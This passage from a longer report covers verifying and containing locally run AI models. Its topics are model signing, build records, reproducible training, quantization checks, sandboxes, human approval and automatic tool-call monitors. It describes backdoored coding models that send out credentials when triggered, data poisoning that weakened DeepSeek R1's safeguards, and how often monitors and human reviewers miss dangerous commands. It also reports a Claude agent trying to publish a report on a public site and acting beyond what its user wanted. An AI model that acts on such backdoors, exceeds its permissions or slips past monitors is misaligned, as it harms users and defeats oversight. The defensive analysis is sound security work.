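A signature log helps only if someone monitors it. The three malicious LiteLLM releases were each online for less than three hours, so a weekly check would have come too late. An automatic alert for every signature in the company's name might have helped, if someone had been available to act on it.

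### Build records

A signature on a finished file doesn't show what went into it, but software publishers can supply that information in a build record. The main standards are SLSA, which sets levels of protection for the build process, and in-toto, which defines a format for signed statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, a SLSA record can include who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything the build used. PyPI and npm, its JavaScript counterpart, already accept signed build records.

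Quantized models need build records because the developer's signature covers only the original weights. As Liu and Tsai point out, a signature from the quantizer doesn't solve this problem. It doesn't link the quantized file to the developer's weights, and a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file.

One proposal is for quantizers to sign a list of their inputs, including the hash of the original weights, the exact settings, the measurements taken from any sample text, and the version and build options of the software. Other people could then repeat the conversion and record in a public log whether they got the same file, so that most users could just read the results.

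Popular models are far from this standard. Liu and Tsai found that none of the 198 GGUF repositories they examined recorded the full build environment. Only 19 named the release of llama.cpp that the publisher had used, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so publishers have to record it elsewhere. However, 148 of the repositories had public source weights and did not withhold the sample-text measurements, by the looser of two definitions. Most repositories therefore mainly lack a short technical note describing the build environment.

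New standards would help only partly. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes recording hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. Liu and Tsai add that a tool's hash identifies the program but doesn't show someone on a different kind of computer how to build an equivalent one. SLSA allows the missing details to be recorded but doesn't require them.

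The reliability of a build record also depends on who writes it. A volunteer who quantizes models on a home computer can enter false details and sign them. Guidance on SLSA therefore recommends automated build services that are hard to tamper with. These services can still produce malware, as LiteLLM's did in October, and a record of that build could have been entirely accurate. A record can also be accurate when an honest volunteer quantizes weights that an attacker has designed to become harmful once quantized.

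### Parts lists

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program. It is most useful after an attack. A firm that learned of the malicious LiteLLM versions could search its SBOMs for the products that contained them. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have versions for AI that can also list models and datasets.

Verma and Patel point out in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that such lists can't detect a backdoor, because a list can name a dataset correctly even if someone has poisoned it. They wrote for Trend Micro, a security company that sells a product for protecting AI systems, but their argument doesn't depend on the product.

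The proposed Model Artifact Trust Standard would extend SPDX with a fuller history of the training data and fine-tuning, hashes of the weights, and the results of tests for hidden triggers. If someone found a poisoned dataset, the history would help investigators work out which models to check. The test results would be less reliable, because current tests miss many backdoors.

Most models don't come with even basic information about their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named the model they were based on and 7.1% named a training dataset in the standard fields. The first figure could never reach 100% because some models have no base model. Uploaders fill in these fields themselves, so some entries may be wrong.

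### How model signing works

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker may need to change only one of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore published a signing format for whole models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the process, which has four main steps:

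1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, settings and vocabulary.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list.
3. The publisher releases the list and signature as one small file alongside the model, which stays unchanged.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature came from the expected publisher.

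The signature covers the whole folder, so it protects more than the weights. If someone altered the chat template in a signed model, as Mir2k did with its own unsigned files, the hashes would no longer match. A strict check also rejects files that are not on the signed list, such as an added script. IBM tells people who check its Granite models to make sure no files have been added, removed or changed.

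The user still has to supply the right identity. For Granite, that identity is an IBM email address, which the user types into the command along with the address of IBM's login service. The format also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name, so one from a stranger proves almost nothing. They are useful inside a company that distributes its own certificates.

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, but users have to check the signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically checks only the hashes. To check a signature, the user has to look up the model's exact version, download it with its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate program. All three downloads come from NVIDIA, so someone who controlled the company's servers could replace them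 together. A careful firm should therefore keep an earlier copy of the certificate.

The example in NVIDIA's instructions is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta developed. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but the user has to take NVIDIA's word that the weights are Meta's. The version label, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", suggests that someone modified the package after Meta released the model. The change may well be an improvement, but Meta hasn't vouched for it.

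Signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use doesn't guarantee that users can trust the model, even if nobody has compromised the training computers. An attacker can poison public training data without breaking into anything, and a dishonest developer doesn't need to break in. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing, on the assumption that those computers are secure, that this process "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". NVIDIA is more careful in its guidance on signing instruction packages for agents: "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

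### Who signs models

A few developers routinely sign their models. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced that the company had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

Google has prototyped automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signs each model on upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account, and shows the result to users. This saves uploaders nearly all the work, which is probably necessary if volunteers are going to take part. But the signature proves only that somebody was logged in to the account. A thief with the password would also get a valid signature, although the public log would record it.

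It is less clear whether OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek sign their open-weight models. Meta employees helped develop the OpenSSF format, but that doesn't show that Meta uses it for Llama. A user can look for a signature file in the developer's repository, but has to get the developer's identity or public key from somewhere else. Nobody appears to have counted how many models on Hugging Face have OpenSSF signatures, or how many users check them.

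### Following one model back to its developer

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is a good test of what the evidence can prove, because its publishers disclose more than most. Suppose a user downloads the common 4-bit version through LM Studio. LM Studio's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct GGUF* names Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, as the source, and credits the quantization to a volunteer called bartowski, who used release b3772 of llama.cpp. LM Studio does not guarantee that the model is secure or virus-free, and warns that it may not monitor what others provide.

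The user can compare the file's hash with that of the file in bartowski's own repository, one of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. bartowski also publishes the full-precision file and the measurements used for quantization, which Liu and Tsai used to repeat the conversion. Their 8-bit version matched bartowski's exactly in all 339 blocks of weights. Their 4-bit version matched in at most 170 blocks, although they tried six software setups.

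This mismatch is not evidence of tampering, because that release of llama.cpp adapts to the processor of the computer that builds it, and nobody recorded which processor bartowski used. Users of the 8-bit file have good evidence that bartowski converted it faithfully, but users of the more popular 4-bit file have only bartowski's word for it.

The next link is between bartowski's full-precision file and the weights Alibaba released. Liu and Tsai checked it for the smaller 1.5B model in the same family and got an identical file. They didn't check it for the 7B model, but anyone with the disk space could.

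There is no evidence beyond that point. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, describes a pretraining dataset of up to 18 trillion tokens but lists its source and collection method as "Unknown". The user has to trust Alibaba, which in turn has to trust that nobody planted anything in the text it collected from strangers.

The evidence is somewhat better for a newer model, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced bartowski's 4-bit version after copying a list of which parts kept higher precision. The list was in the finished file but not in the published description. But IBM's signature doesn't cover bartowski's file, and nobody has checked the step between IBM's weights and bartowski's full-precision copy.

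### When the genuine release is malicious

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to one of his machines were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, become one of its maintainers, and then released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

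Jia Tan had signed both releases as a legitimate maintainer. A hash would have matched, and a parts list would have named the version correctly. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the project's public code, so a build record linking the two might have exposed it. But most of the malicious code was in the public project, disguised as test files.

An established fine-tuner could likewise put a backdoor in a model. Freund noticed the xz backdoor because it made the computer do extra work, which caused a delay. A backdoor in the weights usually causes no such delay, because the model does the same arithmetic with different numbers.

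There may already be a mild example. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which let users get around the model's safeguards. The paper cites an account that Pliny co-wrote. The planted text helped users who wanted forbidden answers, so this isn't a case of a model secretly working against its owner. But if the account is right, a stranger changed the behaviour of a widely used model, and any signature from DeepSeek would still have been genuine.

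### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation shifts some trust from the people who write a record to the company that makes a chip. The chip contains a private key and computes hashes of the software it loads. A user's device sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs along with the hashes so a dishonest operator can't reuse an old report. The device then checks that the chip's maker vouches for the key and that the hashes match software the user accepts.

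Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hashes of its server software in a public log and lets outside experts inspect the software. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it. This gives users much better evidence about what happens to their data than a privacy policy does, which weakens one argument for running a model locally. But Apple makes both the chips and the software, so users still have to trust Apple.

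If the hashes also cover the weights, attestation can show which model answered. This would address part of Provos's complaint about hosted services, because a provider could no longer replace the model unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne want providers to check regularly that the models they serve match reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

Attestation could also help people who download weights. A developer's chips could sign a statement that certain code and data produced weights with a certain hash, and users could compare that hash with the hash of their own copy. Banerjee and Aarne explain that training is harder to check than a finished model because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

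Liu and Tsai would use attestation for quantized models only when nobody can repeat the conversion. They note that even if the hardware is secure, attestation proves only that an approved program ran on the stated inputs. Someone still has to decide whether the program is correct, and a model with a backdoor would also produce a valid attestation report.

| Mechanism | What it proves | Use in software today | Use for models today |
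|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Package installers commonly check hashes | Ollama and NVIDIA's NIM check automatically |
| Signature | Someone with the key or login approved the file | Uneven; 17.59% of public code changes carry one | Routine at NVIDIA and Cohere, experimental at IBM |
| Public log | When someone signed, in full view of others | Available through Sigstore | Optional in the OpenSSF format; part of Kaggle's prototype |
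| Build record | Which inputs and steps the builder reported | PyPI and npm accept them | None of 198 popular GGUF repositories records the full build environment |
| Parts list | Which components the maker declared | Established formats | 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model and 7.1% a dataset |
| Hardware attestation | Which software, and possibly which weights, a chip loaded | Available on some cloud servers | Apple's hosted service; proposed for training and quantization |

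### Proposals and binding rules

Banerjee and Aarne propose that AI companies keep much more detailed internal records. Developers would keep signed records of the model at successive stages of training, along with the data and settings used, and more than one person would have to approve a new model before release. These measures would make it harder for a single employee to add a backdoor in secret.

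The most complete version would save the weights and other details at every training step, which Banerjee and Aarne admit would need too much storage. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, one copy of the weights takes 16 GB. If training took a million steps, saving one copy per step would require

16 GB × 1,000,000 = 16 million GB

or 16 petabytes, before counting anything else. Saving a copy every thousand steps would reduce this to 16,000 GB, but the record would then have gaps.

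Good records of the training data wouldn't make the data clean either. Banerjee and Aarne consider a future model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

250 × 1,150 × 1,000 ≈ 287 million tokens

That is still only 0.00029% of the data. The number 250 comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues with much smaller models and a simple payload, so the true figure could be very different. But the example shows why a developer can't rely on a very good but imperfect filter.

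The report recommends four actions by the US government. It should organise exercises in which experts try to break into AI companies and poison their models, and have its standards agency, NIST, write voluntary security guidance. It should also set up a centre where companies and security agencies share information about threats, and fund research on detecting and containing compromised models. The exercises would be voluntary at first but could become mandatory by the third year for leading developers with large federal contracts.

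These proposals would do little for most people who run models locally. Banerjee and Aarne limit them to the most advanced systems to avoid burdening smaller developers, so they don't cover many local models or the volunteers who quantize them. Tighter security at OpenAI would not protect someone who downloads a fine-tune from a stranger, though better methods for detecting backdoors would help everyone.

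Verma and Patel's proposals for the hubs would reach more local users. They want sites such as Hugging Face to support signing by default, keep a permanent log of every upload and change, and let other software check the signatures and the log. If runtimes ran these checks, they could warn a user when the template in a familiar repository changed. The user would still have to work out whether the change was malicious.

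Existing laws deal more with protecting models than with proving their origin. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Neither law requires a signature that someone downloading a model could check. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further for ordinary software. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers to prepare a parts list covering at least their products' main components. A company that sells a chat program will have to comply. However, the act largely exempts free software that nobody sells, so it is unlikely to apply to a hobbyist who uploads quantized models.

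## Whether a model can be rebuilt from its sources

The surest way to check a build record is to repeat the build and compare the results. Free software projects already do this with ordinary programs. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy.

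### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Programmers publish readable source code, but most people install a program that somebody else has compiled into instructions for the processor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how the compiler attack that Semgrep cites works. He altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. The C compiler is itself written in C, and each new version is compiled with the one before. Thompson made his compiler detect its own source code and add both changes to the result. He compiled it once, deleted the changes from the source and installed the compiled version. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with it got a compiler with the backdoor, "with no trace in source anywhere".

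Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, found a way to catch this. In the simplest case, a suspect compiler *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code *S* with itself. The tester takes an unrelated compiler *T* and compiles *S* twice:

*X* = *T*(*S*)
*Y* = *X*(*S*)

*X* will usually differ from *A*, because two compilers rarely produce the same instructions. But both should do what *S* describes, so given the same input they should produce the same output, and *Y* should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, *Y* won't match, unless *T* contains a compatible one. The tester can choose *T* after the attack, so the attacker can't know which other compiler to corrupt. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been corrupted on purpose.

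A match doesn't mean the compiler is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler's test would not typically detect that, because it shows only that the source matches the program. People can then review the source and rely on what they find.

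Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, has come close to making all its software reproducible. In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in its next release, and 95.6% in the current one. Mismatches usually have innocent causes, such as a timestamp in the file. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the next release no longer accepts new packages that fail the test or updates that stop a package from being reproducible. Exceptions are possible on request.

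Reproducibility also declines over time. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, reports an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that were all reproducible when released. 17% could no longer be built, mostly because something they depended on had disappeared. Of the rest, 94% were identical to the original, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible. Training data would raise the same problem, since a dataset that is only a list of web addresses loses pages every year.

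### What a model would need

The equivalent of source code for a model is everything that determined its weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. Rebuilding the model also requires knowing the order in which it saw the data and having enough computing power to repeat the training.

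A model can be labeled "open source" without all of this. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires code, weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but not the data itself. The top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is stricter and requires the raw data, intermediate copies of the weights and the training logs. Hatta points out that even these don't guarantee a rebuild with identical weights.

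In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) compare the models people can download today with one that their company, Gensyn, trained so that outsiders could check it. The table is based on their account.

| | Weights only: Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi | Weights, data and recipe: OLMo, Apertus, Marin | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Described in part | Published | Published |
| Code and settings | Described in part | Published | Published, but they rely on a proprietary library |
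| Result of a rebuild | No outsider can attempt one | A similar model with slightly different weights | Identical weights |
| What an outsider can check | The finished model | The finished model and the data | The finished model, the data and every training step |

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus from Swiss universities and Marin from an open community project. All three give researchers far more to examine than Qwen or DeepSeek do. But someone who followed one of their training recipes perfectly would still get different weights, and could not tell whether the difference came from rounding or from a few documents that the developer trained on but did not disclose.

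### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. A standard 32-bit number has room for 24 binary digits. Around 100 million, that is enough only for multiples of 8, so 100,000,001 gets rounded back to 100,000,000:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A graphics processor splits a long sum among hundreds of units that work at the same time. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a common method for training language models, each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition depends on which units finish first, so two runs on the same machine can produce slightly different weights. Each run's next training step starts from its own weights, so the runs stay different from then on.

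A finished model can also give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. The differences come largely from other users' requests, because a server processes several requests together and the number in the batch changes how it divides up the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in tests of Qwen3-8B, the server's normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs over 50 trials, while a fixed way of dividing the sums gave one. Someone who runs a model alone on a laptop avoids much of this problem.

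These variations also matter for rebuilding a model, because the last stage of training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated. Different answers lead to different weights. LMSYS's developers, working with another team, got identical training curves from two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that training can be repeated on one setup, but it doesn't show that somebody with different chips would get the same weights.

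### What exact repetition costs

Fixing the order of a sum makes some units wait for others. The cost depends on how much has to match.

| Work | What it makes repeatable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Answers, whatever the batch size | 61.5% slower, by LMSYS's account |
| LMSYS, 2025 | The same | 34.35% slower on average |
| Qiang and colleagues, 2026 | One slow part of training | Up to 37.9% less throughput before their improvements, which made it up to 1.28 times as fast |
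| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | A whole pretraining run, on different kinds of chip | About 5 times slower |

The slowdown from making calculations repeatable on similar hardware is shrinking quickly. If Qiang's two maximum figures applied to the same case, the deterministic version would run at 0.621 × 1.28 ≈ 79% of normal speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for both training and answering questions, with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed on servers with several graphics processors.

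Developers have reason to make training runs exactly repeatable, since that makes it easier to find the cause when one goes wrong. DeepSeek may therefore be able to replay much of its own training, but outsiders can't without the data.

### A training run that outsiders can replay

Repeating a result on another kind of chip is harder. Open-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, does this with RepOps, a Gensyn library that performs every sum in the same order on every chip. Where chips behave differently, RepOps makes them all match the least capable one. For example, it makes NVIDIA's chips turn extremely small numbers into zero, as the Mac did in CertiK's demonstration. A single starting number, or seed, fixes all the random choices and the order of the training text, however many processors share the work.

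Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It published a hash of the model's state for every step and a full copy of the weights every 100 steps. An auditor can load a saved copy, replay the next step on one machine and see whether the hash matches.

Replaying everything alone would be impractical. With eight NVIDIA H100 chips in one server, the software processed 42,100 tokens a second. If one chip managed an eighth of that, a typical step of 4.7 million tokens would take

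4,718,592 ÷ (42,100 ÷ 8) ≈ 900 seconds

or 15 minutes, and all 400 billion tokens would take about 2.4 years. A laptop would need much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

How many steps an auditor needs to replay depends on how a dishonest developer might have distributed the poisoned data. Suppose Gensyn had secretly added 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly's experiments, and had put each in a different step. An auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of catching the fraud. But Souly's 250 documents came to only 420,000 tokens, which would fit easily into one step. If Gensyn had put them all there, the same audit would have only a 1% chance of catching it. A backdoor planted in a single step might fade before training ended, but an auditor can't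 rely on that. The claim that Open-1B's final hash "definitively proves" how Gensyn trained it holds only once someone has replayed every step.

Users also have to trust the people who report the results. Levsen has the same worry about Debian, asking, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and urging others to set up their own rebuilding services.

RepOps is another weak point because the same proprietary library trained the model and checks it, so a hidden flaw could produce the same wrong answer both times. Wheeler's method suggests that a second team could address this by writing its own library to the same fixed rules for rounding and ordering, then comparing the hashes. Gensyn would presumably have to publish those rules in full.

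For now, Open-1B is a demonstration, and few people would choose to run it. It averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ten times as much text, scores 31.9. Open-1B is also a base model, and anyone who used ordinary software to fine-tune it for conversation would produce new weights that the audit doesn't cover.

### Checks that accept an approximate match

Proof-of-learning, which researchers proposed in 2021, avoids the slow arithmetic. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the next saved copy. The verifier has to allow some difference because ordinary training never repeats exactly. A dishonest developer can try to hide a change within that allowance. Donaghy and colleagues warn that this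 method and a similar one, proof-of-training-data, could miss a backdoor, since a few examples are enough to plant one. The objection is sound, although Gensyn is promoting an alternative to these methods.

A cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show, without revealing the data, that a stated calculation had produced the weights. This might suit a company that can't publish its data for legal or commercial reasons. But the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, and users still couldn't search the secret data for poison.

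### Rebuilding only the quantized file

Most people who run a model locally could use a much smaller check, one that shows whether the 4.5 GB file they downloaded really comes from the developer's 16 GB of weights. The tester repeats the quantization, using only the original weights and a full record of the conversion. This requires no training data, and a desktop computer can quantize an 8-billion-weight model quickly.

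That record usually lacks the details of the llama.cpp build, which is why Liu and Tsai could not fully match bartowski's 4-bit file. Publishers could avoid the problem by all using the same build. The runtime could also become reproducible, as Debian's packages are. Chris Lamb, who works on reproducible builds, lists a patch for llama.cpp in his *Free software activities in September 2025*.

A cautious user can already download the developer's weights and quantize them at home, so they don't have to rely on an unknown quantizer. They should still test the result, because careless quantization can ruin a model and even careful quantization can activate an attack hidden in the original weights.

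### Poison that survives a perfect rebuild

If the training data contains a backdoor, an exact rebuild will reproduce it. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. It can expose a developer who used data that isn't on the published list. But if a stranger plants text on a public website and the developer collects it in good faith, that text is on the list and passes every check.

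Ordinary software has this limit too. According to Levsen's slides, insecure software remains insecure when someone builds it reproducibly. But programmers can read source code, which is why Wheeler's test is worth passing. A model's sources are too large for anyone to read. Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents, and a person who read one a minute, day and night, would need about 630 years. If 250 of those documents were poisoned, they would make up one in every 1.3 million. Gensyn relied mainly on filters that the makers of its four public datasets had already applied, which remove duplicates and low-quality text but could miss a well-written poisoned page.

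Published training data is still useful after someone suspects poisoning. If a researcher discovered a poisoned web page, anyone could search Open-1B's training data for it and work out which training step had used it. Gensyn could then retrain without the page from the last copy saved before that step, though it would have to repeat every later step. People who run Qwen or DeepSeek could not find out whether their model was trained on the page.

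## Whether restricting the model contains the damage

Someone who downloads Qwen or DeepSeek can't rebuild the weights or prove them clean, so Rescorla would have that person assume they are compromised and limit what the model can do. Caimito's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), a software consultant's blog post, explains why the limits have to be outside the model. Telling a model to protect passwords may influence its behaviour, but if the operating system blocks the agent from opening the password file, the agent can't read it, however the model was trained.

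The post reports that ProjectDiscovery's backdoored coding model, which cost less than $50, responded to all 50 prompts containing the trigger by requesting a command that would download and run a script to collect passwords and login keys. It behaved normally on 50 ordinary prompts. In a full test, fake credentials reached ProjectDiscovery's server. The theft needed secrets the agent could read, permission to run the command, and an outgoing connection, so removing any one of them would have stopped it.

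### Fewer tools and read-only access

A model without tools cannot steal or delete anything itself. The user has to paste in documents, run any code by hand and report the errors back. This matters little for translation or drafting, but it makes the model far less useful for programming. A person can still carry out the harmful action for the model, as Mir2k's attack required.

Read-only access lets an agent search and summarise files without changing them. OpenClaw is a popular program that runs a model as an agent on the user's own machine. Its *Session permission modes* describes a read-only setting in which the agent can read files in one folder and OpenClaw blocks every command. This would have stopped both ProjectDiscovery's script and SilentCall's upload. It also prevents the agent from altering a spreadsheet or leaving a program behind on an offline laptop. However, the agent can't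 save its work or test the code it suggests.

An agent with read-only access can still leak files if it can send messages or search the web. Limiting which folders it can read therefore matters as much as preventing it from writing. An agent that summarises invoices, for example, needs access only to the invoice folder.

### Sandboxes and permitted addresses

An agent that has to run commands can run them in a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the program's standard sandbox has no network connection, no administrator rights and a system disk it can't write to. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* adds that the software won't connect the sandbox to folders that usually hold credentials, such as remote login keys. SilentCall's models could still issue their upload command there, but the upload would fail without a network connection, and there would be no credentials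 to steal unless the owner had supplied them.

Some jobs need credentials, though. An agent that publishes a website has to log in to the server. The owner can limit the damage by giving the agent a login that works only for that server and expires soon. Similarly, OpenClaw's credentials for agents on rented cloud machines last ten minutes.

The main drawback of a sandbox is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. But Anthropic also found that sandboxing reduced requests for permission by 84% in its own use, since the agent can act freely inside the sandbox.

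If a task needs the internet, the owner can permit a few addresses and block the rest. A programmer might allow the site that supplies software packages and the firm's own code server. This blocks uploads to unlisted addresses, but it also stops the agent from reading a new documentation page until someone adds its address. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox sends commands that need an unlisted address to the user for approval, so each missing address gives the user another decision to make.

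A list of permitted network addresses doesn't limit what the agent sends to them. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody had tampered with the model. An automatic check stopped the attempt, but an address list might not have, because many software firms would have permitted that site.

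### Asking a person

Approving each action by hand should stop any command that the user can recognise as dangerous. But it interrupts the user constantly, and it works only while they read the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That number alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same post describes a more informative experiment, in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

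Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic checks, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also risked nothing of their own in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of the session.

Suppose a user catches each dangerous command with a probability of 13.6%, and a backdoored model issues one on each of ten requests. The chance that the user notices at least one is

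1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 77%

The first command still gets through 86% of the time, and a thief only needs to copy a password once.

Many people turn off some or all of the approval requests. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with all of them turned off, and by June 2026 about half of its active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically.

People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. This doesn't prove that they read plans more closely, since they may disagree with them more often. Still, it makes sense to save human approval for rare actions with serious consequences, as Buterin does by approving each message before it goes to another person.

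### Checking each tool call automatically

Using software to check commands avoids the fatigue of reviewing them by hand. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, without needing access to the model's weights. A small classifier with 66 million weights first labels the call safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. In the recommended version, only critical calls go to a second language model, which uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, deleting a folder may be fine if the user asked for it.

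The team tested several versions on 10,007 tool calls, some legitimate and some containing SilentCall's upload command. The table's fourth column applies each false-positive rate to an agent making 300 legitimate calls a day.

| Version | Payloads caught | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Average time added per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 49 | 4 ms |
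| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 5 | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 13 | 764 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 2 | 658 ms |
| GPT-5 nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 2 | 1,990 ms |

For the recommended version, the calculation is

300 × 0.0173 ≈ 5.2

or about five false alarms a day. GPT-5 nano would cut this to two, but it is a hosted model, so the user would be sending conversations to OpenAI. The smallest judge is no bargain either, because it cleared two payloads that the classifier had correctly marked as critical.

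The delay in everyday use would probably be shorter than 520 milliseconds. In the test, 42.9% of calls went to the judge, including every payload and about 16.35% of the legitimate calls. If *m* is the malicious share of the test calls, then

*m* + 0.1635 × (1 − *m*) = 0.429, so *m* ≈ 0.32

Almost a third of the calls were malicious, far more than any real user would see. The judge took about 1,200 milliseconds for each call it received. If only 16.35% of calls reached it, it would add an average of roughly 200 milliseconds per call, or about a minute over 300 calls, on hardware as fast as the team's.

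If each of the five false alarms a day goes to a person, they are more of a problem than the delay. In 200 working days, that person would see about 1,000 harmless alarms and might approve the first real one out of habit. Claude Code instead gives the agent the reason for a block, and the agent looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That is reasonable if the model's mistakes are accidental, but with weights from a stranger, it would be wiser to stop the agent the first time it tries to send out credentials.

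The main weakness of the test is that every malicious call carried the same payload. Pallakonda and colleagues say their detection rate measures how consistently the monitor catches this payload in different conversations, not how well it would catch others. Encouragingly, the payload was not in the classifier's training data. But it uploads a machine's credentials to outside storage, and few commands are more obviously dangerous.

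Anthropic has tested its own checker on more varied dangers. Its engineers reported that an early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send out data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It also missed nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In the later experiment with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

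None of these tests used a backdoored agent. The design still suits one in an important respect, because the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. But the checker's model is hosted, like GPT-5 nano.

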